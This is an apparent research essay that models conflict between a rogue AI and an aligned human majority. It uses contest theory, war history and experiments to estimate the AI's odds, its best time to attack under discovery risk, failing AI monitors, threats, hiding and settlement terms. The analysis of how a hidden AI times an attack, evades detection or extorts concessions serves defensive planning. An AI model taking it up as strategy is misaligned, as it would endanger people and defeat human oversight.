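The commenter named two exceptions. Someone with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. A race to launch the first probes could also disadvantage people who want to think before they act. The 80% figure is one person's guess, and Carlsmith was surprised that so many people feel confident about warfare between galaxies.

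Any advantage for defenders would protect only the places people had already settled. In the first decades of a conflict with a rogue AI, nearly everyone would still live on one planet, and the AI's servers would probably be there too.

### When waiting beats fighting

Growth also gives fighting an opportunity cost for a rogue AI. Even if the AI consumes nothing, it can't reinvest what it spends on fighting, and at a continuously compounded return of 30% a year, each unit spent today would have grown to about 20 in ten years. The majority's resources grow as well, so the AI gains by waiting only if its share of the total rises.

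The square-root rule determines how much the AI gains by waiting. The rule holds when m is 1 and the majority values winning as much as all existing resources. An AI that attacks now with 1% of resources has a 10% chance of winning. If the majority always consumes a third of its income, the AI will hold about 7% of resources after 20 years and have a 26% chance. If the majority consumes a fixed amount, the AI's chance will never rise above 12%.

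The danger for the AI is that people find it first. Suppose that each year there is a risk h that they discover it and shut it down before it can fight. The chance that it is still hidden after t years is e^(−ht). Its overall chance of success is therefore

e^(−ht) · √ρ(t)

where ρ(t) is its resource share after t years. Because of the square root, a 10% rise in its share raises its chance of winning by only about 5%. The AI should wait as long as half the growth rate of its share is higher than h.

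| Yearly risk of discovery | Best time to attack (majority consumes a fixed fraction) | AI's overall chance | Best time to attack (majority consumes a fixed amount) | AI's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 60 years | 49% | After 6 years | 11% |
| 2% | After 50 years | 28% | After 4 years | 10% |
| 4% | After 32 years | 12% | After 1 year | 10% |
| 5% or more | At once | 10% | At once | 10% |

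If investigators found one in twenty hidden AIs each year, a hidden AI would no longer have a reason to wait and would attack sooner. An early attack is safer for the majority than letting the AI become strong, though it would hardly seem like a success at the time.

Greater decisiveness makes waiting more attractive. A small AI does better to wait as long as the risk of discovery is below m/(m + 1) times the growth rate of its share. If the share grows by 10% a year, this threshold is 5% at m = 1, 6.7% at m = 2 and 7.5% at m = 3. Waiting is also more attractive if discovery would only force the AI to fight earlier than planned, because it would fight with whatever it had at that point and lose nothing by having tried to hide.

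An AI whose share is falling should attack at once if it is going to attack at all. For example, if a rogue AI spent half its income on hiding while the majority consumed a third of its own income, the AI's share would shrink by about 5% a year and its chance of winning would halve in 28 years.

Saving more protects the majority from slowly losing its share to the AI, but it can also make an attack more likely in the short run. If people let the AI keep what it earns and always consume a third of their income, the AI can end up with nearly everything peacefully, so it would be foolish to risk an attack. If they consume a fixed amount instead, the AI will never get more than 1.5% of the world peacefully, while attacking now would give it a 10% chance of getting all of it. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would then attack.

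The majority could also arm while the AI waits. Against an AI with 1% of the world's resources, under the square-root rule, the majority puts about 9% of the world's resources into the conflict. To hold the AI's chance at 10% while always consuming a third of its own income, the majority would have to increase its defences by 30% a year, as fast as the AI grows. It could do this for at most about 24 years, since that figure ignores the growth it gives up to build them. By then the AI would own a tenth of the world, and all the majority's resources would be going into defence.

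A build-up that the AI can see coming would instead prompt it to attack early. Suppose the majority announces that in five years it will double the effort it would otherwise make. If the AI waits until then, its chance of success will be about 7%, compared with 13% without the build-up, and it will need 12 years from the announcement just to get back to 10%. So it would attack before the five years are up. The majority would do better to arm quickly and tell nobody until the defences are ready.

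## What do wars and laboratory contests show?

Russia's economy is about twelve times as large as Ukraine's, but in 2025 Russia spent only 2.3 times as much on its armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that Ukraine spent 40% of its output on its military and Russia 7.5%. If both had spent the same fraction of output, Ukraine would have had an 8% chance of winning under the ratio form with m at 1. With their actual spending, the formula gives Ukraine a 31% chance, even without counting weapons that other countries donated.

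This is roughly what Christiano expected of a small AI facing a large but half-hearted majority. But in Ukraine only the smaller side is fighting for its survival. A rogue AI that tried to take over the world would threaten the larger side's survival too, and large countries have spent far more than 7.5% when they believed their survival was at stake.

### How much do countries divert?

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) gives military spending as a share of national income for six great powers. The table compares their peak years with SIPRI's figures for 2025. The third column compares an AI that spends everything with a majority that spends the same share as the country in that row. The last column gives the AI's chance of winning if it has 1% of the world's resources and m is 1.

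| Country and year | Military share of output | AI's share of its own resources ÷ majority's | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 2.5% | 40 | 29% |
| Russia, 2025 | 7.5% | 13 | 12% |
| Israel, 2025 | 7.8% | 13 | 11% |
| Italy, 1941 | 23% | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| United States, 1944 | 45% | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| Britain, 1943 | 55% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Soviet Union, 1942–43 | 61% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
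| Germany, 1943 | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Japan, 1944 | 76% | 1.3 | 1.3% |

An AI that spends everything has a huge advantage in commitment over a world at peace but a small one over a society in total war. It would need 29% of the world's resources to match a majority that mobilised like Ukraine, and 43% to match one that mobilised like Japan.

Japan's war effort shows how little full commitment achieves against a much richer enemy that is also trying hard. In 1944 American output was about eight times Japan's. Japan spent 76% of its output on the war and the United States 42% (both in current prices, from Harrison), so the ratio of war spending was still 4.4 to one, and the United States was fighting Germany as well. Harrison concludes that Japan's high share made no difference to the outcome because its economy was so much smaller than those of its enemies. The two economies on the eastern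 front were much closer in size, and the degree of mobilisation mattered a great deal there.

Fear alone doesn't produce a high share. Italy's share stayed at about 21% in 1943, even as the Allies were invading. Harrison blames the Allied blockade, which cut off coal, oil and other materials that Italy couldn't produce. Harrison (2004) finds in *Why the Rich Won* that a country's level of economic development explains most of the variation in how far it mobilised in the two world wars. Poor economies tended to collapse under the strain. As factories switched to weapons, they had less to sell to farmers, so farmers sent less food to the towns. This is encouraging for an aligned majority, which would be rich and control most of its own supplies, though it would depend on a few complicated supply chains for things like chips.

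The amount of output left for civilians during the Second World War varied greatly between countries. American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, partly because so much capacity had been idle before the war. The output left for civilians in 1944 was about as large as the country's total output in 1938. In the Soviet Union, which had lost territory, the output left for civilians in 1943 was only about a third of total output in 1938. An aligned majority could maintain civilian output as the United States did only if it had spare capacity or could grow very fast.

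Ukraine has had outside help, which humanity as a whole could not get. Its partners gave or lent its government $52.2 billion in 2025, when its military spending was $84.1 billion. If each dollar of that support freed a dollar of Ukraine's own money for the army, outsiders paid for $52.2 billion of the military spending and Ukrainians paid for the rest, which was about 15% of their output. Ukrainians are still giving up more than Russians relative to output. A projection that Chowdhury and Topolyan cite puts the cost of the war over six years at 193% of a year's output for Ukraine and about two thirds of a year's output for Russia, though Russia's cost is larger in dollars.

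### Would people mobilise like this against a small enemy?

The great powers of the 1940s were fighting enemies of roughly their own size. In 1943 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together produced 2.7 times as much as Germany, Italy and Japan, and spent 2.4 times as much on the war. We can use these figures to estimate the stake multiple on which the Allies were acting. If x and y are the two sides' efforts as fractions of their combined output, the best-reply formula for m = 1 gives

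v = (x + y)²/x

With the Axis at 0.145 and the Allies at 0.35, v comes to about 1.7.

That is surprisingly low for a war that many people saw as a fight for survival. A majority with the same stake multiple would put only about 12% of the world's resources into fighting an AI that held 1%, and the AI would have an 8% chance of winning. The Allies spent nearly half their output because the Axis was strong, and an equally determined majority would spend much less against a weak opponent.

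The estimate is rough because it is based on counting a year's output as all the two sides had, and on the assumption that the Allies could have spent more. If they were already close to their limit, their true stake was higher. Still, the estimate is a reason not to read the high shares in the table as a forecast of what people would do against a small rogue AI, even one that frightened them.

Mobilisation also takes time. The Soviet Union shifted fastest of the six powers, moving 44% of national output from civilian to military use between 1940 and 1942. In their largest two-year shifts, Britain moved 38% and the United States about 32%. Germany and Japan made most of their conquests before their enemies had finished mobilising. Harrison divides the war into two periods. In the first, surprise and skill counted for more than output. The Allies avoided defeat in that period, which allowed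 their larger economies to wear down the smaller ones in the second, from 1942.

A rogue AI's best chance would similarly come before the majority had mobilised. Companies can redirect computing power within a day, so part of the response could be much faster than in 1941. Building new defences, or getting several governments to agree on a shutdown, could still take months.

### Wars that the weaker side won

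Some very weak opponents have beaten great powers. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, compared several such conflicts, including Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden and Vietnam. In most of these cases the insurgents got what they wanted, so the comparison can suggest how weak sides win but not how often.

Mack's explanation is that the insurgents could not invade the great power's homeland, while the great power was occupying theirs. The war was therefore total for the insurgents but limited for the great power, where it had to compete with the government's other work for money and attention. Mack argued that disputes over guns or butter are inevitable in a limited war but would be inconceivable in a total one, because guns would automatically come first.

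The United States never had as much as 0.25% of its population fighting in Vietnam. France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 with only 3% of its forces in Indochina involved, but the shock destroyed the government's ability to carry on. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebels' organisation in the capital, but France still gave up the country within four years. The insurgents could win without defeating these armies if they kept fighting until the public or the ruling elite in the United States or France decided that the war wasn't worth continuing.

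Russia may now be under some of the same pressure, although much less than Ukraine is. SIPRI (2026) reports that Russia plans to reduce its military spending in the coming years, apparently because of budget strain, a new concern with cost-effectiveness and changes in the weapons it needs.

Arreguín-Toft (2001) argued in *How the Weak Win Wars* that strategy explains the outcomes of asymmetric wars better than unequal interests do. For wars from 1800 to 1998, Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side's total was at least ten times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars.

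Arreguín-Toft then classified how each side fought. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. An indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will, with the weak side using guerrilla warfare or the strong side attacking civilians. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years instead of 2.7. Their share of asymmetric wars rose from 6% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950, which might explain why weak sides have been winning more often.

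The case counts make this less impressive. A summary by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a later version of the results, with data up to 2003. It lists 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and only 22 in which they used opposite approaches. The weak side therefore won about 35 of the same-approach wars and 14 of the opposite-approach wars, so most of its victories came in wars where the theory favoured the strong side. If weak sides had won the 22 opposite-approach wars at the same rate as the others, they would have had 40 victories in total instead of 49. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side.

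The political scientist Patricia Sullivan looked instead at what the strong side wanted. According to the University of Georgia, Sullivan analysed all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary. A power can achieve some aims, such as removing a government, by brute force. For others, such as making a government change its policy, it needs the target to comply. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* page summarises an article from 2008 in which major powers achieved 75% of their brute-force aims, in 15 months on average. When they needed compliance, they succeeded less than half the time and took 36 months. Sullivan's model gave the American war in Iraq, then under way, about a 26% chance of success.

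### Was resolve the cause?

Arreguín-Toft objected to Mack's explanation on several grounds. A strong country can care intensely about a small war. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa because it thought the security of its whole empire depended on the sea route to India, and the United States believed losing Vietnam would endanger its position in the world. A country's resolve may also grow once it has started fighting. And if a large gap in power always produced a large gap in resolve, weak sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1970, but they didn't.

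Arreguín-Toft accepted that strong countries often leave because people at home turn against the war. In his view, though, the wrong strategy causes a delay, which wears down the public's resolve. Sullivan's work suggests that strong countries also make the mistake of starting wars without knowing what winning will require. This mistake is more likely when success depends on how much suffering the other side will tolerate. The weak side's resolve should therefore matter more when the strong side needs its compliance than when the strong side can take what it wants by force.

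These explanations are hard to separate. Guerrilla warfare leaves the fighters' farms and families in the enemy's hands, so only people with strong resolve are likely to choose it. A correlation between guerrilla strategy and victory could therefore be partly due to the fighters' resolve.

The same difficulty affects any estimate of decisiveness from these wars. Suppose that the strong side had exactly ten times the power of the weak side and lost 28% of the time, as in the later data. If both sides had committed the same fraction of their power, m would be about 0.4. If the strong side's fraction had been a quarter of the weak side's, m would be about 1, and if it had been a sixth, about 1.8. We can't tell from the win rate alone whether strong countries lost because force doesn't decide wars or because they used so little of it.

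The two readings have very different consequences for an aligned majority. If m is 0.4, an AI with 1% of the world's resources has a 14% chance of winning even against a majority that commits all its resources. If m is 1.8, its chance is about 0.03%. The Second World War fits the higher value better, since both coalitions mobilised heavily and the larger one won, but a single war is weak evidence.

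The square-root rule would give a side facing odds of ten to one a 30% chance, which is close to the actual record. The match is probably a coincidence. Many of the wars were far more lopsided. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States had more than a hundred times North Vietnam's power, so the rule would give North Vietnam at most a 10% chance. The measure also exaggerates differences in size, because a country with three times as many people and three times as many soldiers counts as nine times as powerful. And countries that expected to lose often gave in without a war, so the wars that took place probably include too many in which the weak side had some hidden strength.

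Virtual worlds let researchers observe many more battles. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018) used them in *How does size matter for military success?*, which *A typology of military conflict based on the Hirshleifer contest* cites. A game's servers can record the forces on both sides of every fight, which historians rarely know. But players also avoid fights they expect to lose, and a player who loses a ship can buy another, so an exponent that fits a game may not fit a fight for survival.

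### Nowhere to withdraw to

The French could leave Algeria and go on living in France. Most of Mack's weak winners succeeded by persuading a foreign power to go home. If a rogue AI wanted to control the whole world, humans would have nowhere to withdraw to. By Mack's argument, the majority would behave as Britain did in 1940, when people accepted sacrifices they would have rejected in a colonial war.

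A rogue AI's chances depend largely on what it wants. Henry Kissinger's remark, quoted by Mack, that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose" is true only of a guerrilla who wants the enemy to leave. None of the insurgents Mack discusses could have conquered France or the United States. A rogue AI that wanted only to keep a few servers running might also win by not losing, because people could get tired of searching for it. An AI that wanted everyone else's resources would eventually have to overpower the majority.

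People might also mistake the beginning of a total war for a limited one. If the AI did little visible damage for several years, the search for it would compete with schools and pensions for money, and politicians could reasonably ask whether another billion was worth spending. The majority would then be holding back, as great powers have in limited wars, even though it had to win this one.

Sullivan's distinction is more favourable to the majority. Shutting down a server is a brute-force aim, since it doesn't require the AI to agree to anything. Making an AI reveal where it has hidden its other copies would require its compliance, and an AI that expects to be deleted has little reason to comply.

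Arreguín-Toft holds that guerrillas need a safe place to hide and a population that supports them. A rogue AI might hide on computers that nobody inspects, or in a state that refuses inspections. Its supporters might be people it pays or persuades. Strong countries have often destroyed guerrillas' refuges by terrible means. Russia defeated the Murids of the Caucasus in the nineteenth century after cutting down much of Chechnya's forest, which had protected them from artillery. Inspecting data centres would be far less destructive, although people would have to give up some privacy.

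### Contests in the laboratory

Experimenters can set each side's resources, the prize and the value of m separately, whereas in wars these vary together. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power with paid subjects. Each subject divided an endowment between fighting and production, and the two sides then split their joint output according to how much each had put into fighting. The experimenters compared contests with m at 1 and m at 4.

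The simplest guns-and-butter model predicts that a side with a fifth of the resources gets 45% of the output when m, the decisiveness of fighting, is 1, and about 15% when m is 4. In the experiment, poorer subjects likewise gained ground on richer ones when fighting was not very decisive and lost ground when it was. The poorer subjects fought harder without being fanatics, since they wanted money to spend like anyone else. This supports the model's prediction that a small rogue AI would fight hard even if it had other uses for its resources.

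Other experiments give one side something to defend. In a 2018 experiment by Chowdhury and others, which Chowdhury and Topolyan summarise, the defender owned the prize from the start and lost it if the attacker won. The prize was worth the same to both, so in the standard model they should have made equal efforts, but the defenders spent more. The experimenters attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it.

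Loss aversion would help an aligned majority because it already owns nearly everything. If people felt a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, v would double. Under the square-root rule, an AI with 1% of the resources would then have a 7% chance of winning instead of 10%. The effect would be weaker if people lost control so gradually that they never felt a loss, for example by handing decisions one at a time to AI systems that seemed to make them well.

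De Dreu and others (2019) also found that defenders spend more than attackers. People who were empathetic or cautious in their decisions attacked less, but these traits didn't explain how people defended. We shouldn't expect a rogue AI to hold back for the same reasons. It might have picked up some caution or concern for others from its training, but an AI with much of either would be less likely to attack in the first place.

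Part of the gap between attackers and defenders can be explained without psychology. Suppose each side has ten coins and secretly decides how many to spend. The attacker wins only by spending more than the defender, and then takes whatever coins the defender has left. If both are perfectly selfish and rational, the attacker spends 2.6 coins on average and the defender 3.4. The attacker spends nothing 40% of the time, since that is safe for an attacker, while a defender who does the same risks losing everything. The attacker wins about a third of the time.

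An AI that expected people to delete it could not stay safely out of the conflict, so it would also lack this reason to attack less. We can therefore probably learn more from the experiments about how the majority would behave than about how the AI would.

People in laboratory contests also tend to spend too much. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that in the median one, subjects spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. If a majority overspent by that much against an AI with 1% of the resources, the AI's chance of winning would fall from 10% to 6%, and the AI could not respond because it would already be spending everything. But unlike a student who enjoys winning, a government has to persuade taxpayers before it can overspend.

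The sums in these experiments are also small, and subjects usually know the rules and play many rounds, so they can learn from a defeat. People facing a rogue AI would know neither m nor the AI's resources, and might get only one attempt. The direction of the results seems more likely to carry over to such a conflict than their size.

A defender with many places to defend may put in less effort rather than more. In an experiment by Deck and Sheremeta (2012), which Chowdhury and Topolyan also describe, two players fought over a series of battlefields, and the higher bid won each one. The attacker needed to win only one, while the defender had to win them all. Defenders tried to fight for every battlefield when the prize was valuable enough, and stopped fighting when it wasn't.

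A majority that has to protect every power station and laboratory is in a similar position if a single breach would defeat it. If its stake is too low, it will spend too little when it has one site to defend, but when it has a hundred it may decide to protect none, because protecting only ninety-nine would be a waste of money.

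## Can the majority change what each side stands to gain or lose?

The majority can put in more effort, give up less to do so, take resources away from the rogue AI, or give the AI something it would lose by fighting. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use m = 1 and assume the majority values winning as much as all existing resources. Under these assumptions, an AI with 1% of the world's resources has a 10% chance of winning, and the majority spends 9% of them resisting it.

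### Cheaper effort and larger reserves

If the majority halves what it gives up for each unit of effort, it acts as if its stake had doubled, which lowers the AI's chance of winning from 10% to 7%. Software that finds and repairs security holes might make this possible, because one repair can protect every computer that runs the same program.

A reserve changes the odds only if it is bigger than the effort the majority would otherwise make. Suppose the majority has already put 5% of the world's resources into defences that have no other use. If it would have committed 9% without a reserve, it uses these defences when the AI attacks and adds only another 4%, so the AI's chance of winning is still 10%. With 20% of the world's resources in reserve, the AI's chance would be about 5%.

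The better argument for a smaller reserve is that the fight could be over before the majority had time to mobilise. In that case, if the majority had only the 2.5% of output that now goes to armed forces, the AI would have a 29% chance of winning. A reserve of 9% of output, ready on the first day, would bring this back down to 10%.

Keeping 9% of the world's resources idle would be very expensive. It would cost much less to use them to serve people in peacetime and switch them to defence in an emergency. If the emergency came once a century and lasted a year, the lost services would average 0.09% of the world's resources a year. Governments would also have to pay for tested software, regular drills and legal powers over data centres. Even if these added 5% to the cost of the capacity, the total would be only about 0.5% a year. But a rogue AI could break into these machines in advance, so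 the majority would still want some reserves disconnected from everything else.

More effort by the majority stops being enough when the AI can match everything the majority can divert. A majority that protects present living standards can divert about 30% of its resources, which an AI with 23% of the world's resources would match. If people accepted a subsistence standard of living, the AI would need 49%. Considering computing power alone, the AI would need about 38% of the world total if the majority could switch 60% of its chips to defence.

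A visible reserve might also deter an attack, depending on how decisive the contest is. An AI that could peacefully keep 1% of the world's resources, and that values resources in proportion to their amount, would attack only if its chance of winning was above 1%. To lower that chance to 1%, the majority would have to commit everything it owns at m = 1, but only a tenth of the world's resources at m = 2.

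### Taking resources from the AI

Destroying a small AI's resources is worth far more to the majority than the resources' market price. If the AI holds a share ρ of the world's resources, the majority expects to end up with (1 − √ρ)² of the world's potential output, which is 81% when ρ is 1%. If the majority first destroyed three quarters of that AI's resources, it would expect 90%. It should therefore be willing to spend up to twelve times the market value of the destroyed servers and bank accounts to find and destroy them.

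The majority gains 1/√ρ − 1 units from destroying one more unit of the AI's resources, where ρ is the AI's share of all resources. That gain is 9 units if the AI has 1% of the resources, about 2 if it has 10%, and 1 if it has 25%. Above 25%, the majority gains less than one unit for each unit it destroys, although capturing the resources intact could still be worthwhile.

Christiano pointed out that a majority can tax savers, which would matter if the AI was growing quietly instead of fighting. In the earlier growth example, the AI's resources grow at 30% a year and the majority's at 20%. A yearly tax of 10% on all wealth would close the gap if the revenue went back to people and they saved it, because the AI would pay the tax and get nothing back. Much of the tax would fall on patient human savers, including any foundation or national fund meant to keep pace with the AI. Governments could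 exempt such funds, but that would give a rogue AI a good reason to pose as a charity.

The rogue AI would presumably try to avoid the tax anyway. Investigators could hold its share steady by finding and confiscating a tenth of its assets each year. If they took a fifth each year, its share would halve about every seven years.

Christiano also noted that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that if copying unaligned AIs proved too hard, governments could coordinate to prevent such AIs from arising. An AI with 1% of the resources doesn't have an equivalent option, because it can't outlaw the other 99%.

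According to a 2025 RAND report cited in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), stopping an AI that has spread across the internet might require a global internet shutdown. If a shutdown halved world output for a month, it would cost about 4% of a year's output. If we count a year's output as everything at stake, the majority would lose about 18% of it to an AI that has 1%, half through spending and half through the risk of defeat. A shutdown would then be worth trying if it had better than about a one in four chance of eliminating the AI.

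Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a related calculation of when confiscation fails. In the paper, aligned AI systems leave part of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything, so they grow faster. Monitors catch some misaligned systems and take resources from them. If aligned systems leave humans 20% of their resources, misaligned ones spread unless monitors take more than 20% of theirs on average.

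Monitors that caught half of the misaligned systems and took everything they had would easily manage that. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they get worse at catching misaligned systems as misalignment spreads. In this example, once misaligned systems make up 60% of the population, monitors catch fewer than one in five of them, and the misaligned systems take over.

Hunting for rogue AIs also makes them harder to deter, because the threat of further punishment doesn't work on an AI that already expects people to delete it.

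### Letting an AI own things

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can delete or retrain it at will. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, respond to this problem by proposing that AIs with human-level abilities should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often pursue goals the public doesn't share.

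They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 units. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. So both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein find a right not to be deleted too fragile to solve this. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to leave it more than 1,000 units to make obedience better than rebellion, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves to gain anything by exploiting it. This is possible with 5,000 units to divide. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 units instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides, though the original dilemma would be unchanged. AIs would also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that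 costs them money.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a contract like this, whereas a contract not to destroy each other wouldn't be credible, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more from peace than the 5,000 units it would get from a successful attack.

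That total ignores discounting, which they expect would only raise the number of trades needed, but discounting could make peace impossible. If each trade is worth a fraction r less to the AI than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only when r is below 0.06%. At a thousand trades a year, the AI could discount the future by as much as 45% a year and still prefer peace, but at fifty trades a year the limit is 3%. An AI that thought the next government might cancel its rights would discount future trade heavily, even if it was otherwise patient.

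The comparison also overstates the case for peace because it lets the gains from trade grow for as long as trade continues but keeps the attacker's 5,000 fixed. A victorious AI could go on building and inventing for centuries with everything it had taken. The AI should therefore compare a future in which people help it with one in which it has their resources but not their help.

How much people could contribute to an AI's goals depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which makes it worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is better spent elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers and that was short of chips might pay people to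 look after its servers, even if its robots could do the work better.

This fails if the AI is short of something people need to stay alive. People now use an average of about 2.4 kilowatts of energy each, counting all fuels, while the Nvidia server described earlier needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. An AI that was short of energy might see each person as using power that could run roughly two more chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over power production and let people starve.

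They also make an exception for an AI so powerful that it needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them. They think such an AI would have to be extremely capable, since it would need to win with almost no losses and before people could destroy anything it wanted.

Trade seems to reduce violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of those conflicts would keep needing food, work and customers, and an AI might not.

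Rights would also help an AI gather the resources for an attack. Salib and Goldstein would make these rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself without oversight or keep its affairs fully private. Fines could start to deter an AI that owns property, because a court could take that property away. But rights give a rogue AI a reason to come out of hiding only if people can convince it that they won't delete it once it does.

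### The price of a settlement

Unequal costs of conflict affect a peaceful settlement as well as a war, because neither side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that both sides are equally likely to win and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

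If an AI has 1% of the world's resources, fighting uses up 10% of the total. The AI expects to end up with 9% after a fight and the majority with 81%, so a settlement would give the AI between 9% and 19%. The next table extends this to larger AIs. The third column gives the most the majority would concede, and the fourth assumes that the two sides split the savings from peace equally.

| AI's resource share | Least the AI would accept | Most the majority would concede | AI's share under an equal split |
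|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 19% | 14% |
| 4% | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 37% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

A small AI would demand many times what it already owns. Secure property would satisfy an AI with 1% only if trade made its holdings about nine times as valuable. An AI with 10% would need its holdings to become about 2.2 times as valuable, and one with 25% would be content with what it had. In this model, rights and trade are therefore least likely to satisfy the small rogue AI that Christiano had in mind.

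The settlement also depends on what else each side would lose in a war. Suppose a war would kill people and wreck farmland, so that the majority lost a fifth of the value of whatever it ended up with, and that the AI didn't care about this damage. The majority would then expect fighting to be worth 65% of the world's resources instead of 81%. It would concede up to 35%, and splitting the gains from avoiding war equally would give the AI 22%. If masks, vaccines and food stores reduced the majority's loss to a twentieth, the AI would get 16%, so these defences would save the majority 6% of the world's resources even if nobody fought.

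Giving the AI servers or money could be dangerous. An AI that received 14% could threaten another war, and a second settlement on the same terms would give it 42%. The majority would do better to give the AI things it wants for their own sake, for example by running its calculations on the majority's machines and handing over the answers. This suits an AI with satiable goals, but not one that wants influence or, like Carlsmith's locusts, growth itself.

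### When the AI no longer needs people

Mohseni gives conditions under which a peaceful settlement would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. If humans get a share x of all resources, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1. If AI makes resources three times as productive, they need only a third as much to live equally well. In general, the share they need is 1/s.

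The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep if humans stopped contributing. If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI, and the AI loses a fraction γ of the most it could produce.

If an AI doesn't care about humans, it will leave them as well off as before only if

1/s < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is the humans' leverage, which combines what the AI would lose without their help and the damage they could do to it. If the AI is fully independent, their leverage is just γ, the fraction of its output they can destroy. The AI keeps 1 − x of its possible output if it settles and 1 − γ if bargaining fails, so it will never concede more than γ. Humans can then stay as well off as before only if the share they need is smaller than γ.

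Suppose that s is 3 and humans could destroy 40% of a fully independent AI's output. They need at least 33% for a good settlement, so one is possible. It isn't guaranteed, because the outcome also depends on what humans would lose. The table gives the settlement that Mohseni's bargaining formula produces if both sides have equal bargaining power.

| Humans' loss if bargaining fails (δ) | Share humans get | Humans' payoff compared with before AI |
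|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 16% lower |
| 20% | 31% | 4% lower |
| 0% | 37% | 5% higher |

If humans expect failed bargaining to take half of what they had, they accept a quarter of the world's resources and end up worse off than before AI, even without a fight. Mohseni proves that when the AI loses nothing from failed bargaining, making humans less vulnerable never reduces their share.

Comparative advantage is not enough to support Salib and Goldstein's argument here, because it implies only that people add something to the AI's output, not that they add enough. If losing their help would reduce the AI's output by 5% and they need a third of the resources, they would also have to be able to destroy more than 28% of its output. Their help also gives them little bargaining power if the AI can buy it from any of several competing groups, because those groups would undercut one another.

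Greater AI capability can also weaken the threat. If the AI's possible output grew tenfold while humans could do no more damage than before, γ would fall from 40% to 4%. Humans would then need resources to become more than 25 times as productive in their hands. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable, and the argument that trade will eventually fail depends on this assumption.

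The standard is demanding, since people could be somewhat worse off than before AI and still have lives worth living. A satiable AI might also leave people alone without any bargain. But a majority that relies on its leverage should use it early. An AI that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so Mohseni recommends building ways to enforce those terms while humans can still stop its development. Mohseni also warns against a rule of shutting down any AI as soon as it proves highly capable, because even a well-meaning AI would then have a reason to hide its abilities.

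### Threats and recklessness

A minority can make some threats even if it couldn't win a war. Suppose a minority that holds 1 of 100 units of resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority would have to give up 49 of its 99 units. Giving in makes sense only if the minority has at least about an even chance of carrying out the threat. If the chance is 10%, the majority should refuse, but it might still be tempted to give up a tenth of its share.

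Giving in to an AI's threats would encourage others to make them, and two such groups could together demand the whole world. An AI would have less reason to threaten a majority known never to give in, since an AI that wants resources gains nothing by destroying them. But the AI might also find a way to commit itself in advance to carrying out its threat. It is safer to guard against the threat itself, which reduces both what the majority would lose by giving in and the damage if it refuses.

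Christiano also listed recklessness as an advantage that people might be unable to copy. An AI that is indifferent to destruction can take risks that people would refuse. An AI that cares about the result might also gamble if it starts with very little. Suppose an untested technology doubles the effort a side gets from its resources but has a one in ten chance of destroying everything. For an AI with 1% of the resources, using it raises the chance of winning a world that survives from 10% to about 13%. If the majority took the same gamble, its expected output would fall from 81% to 78%.

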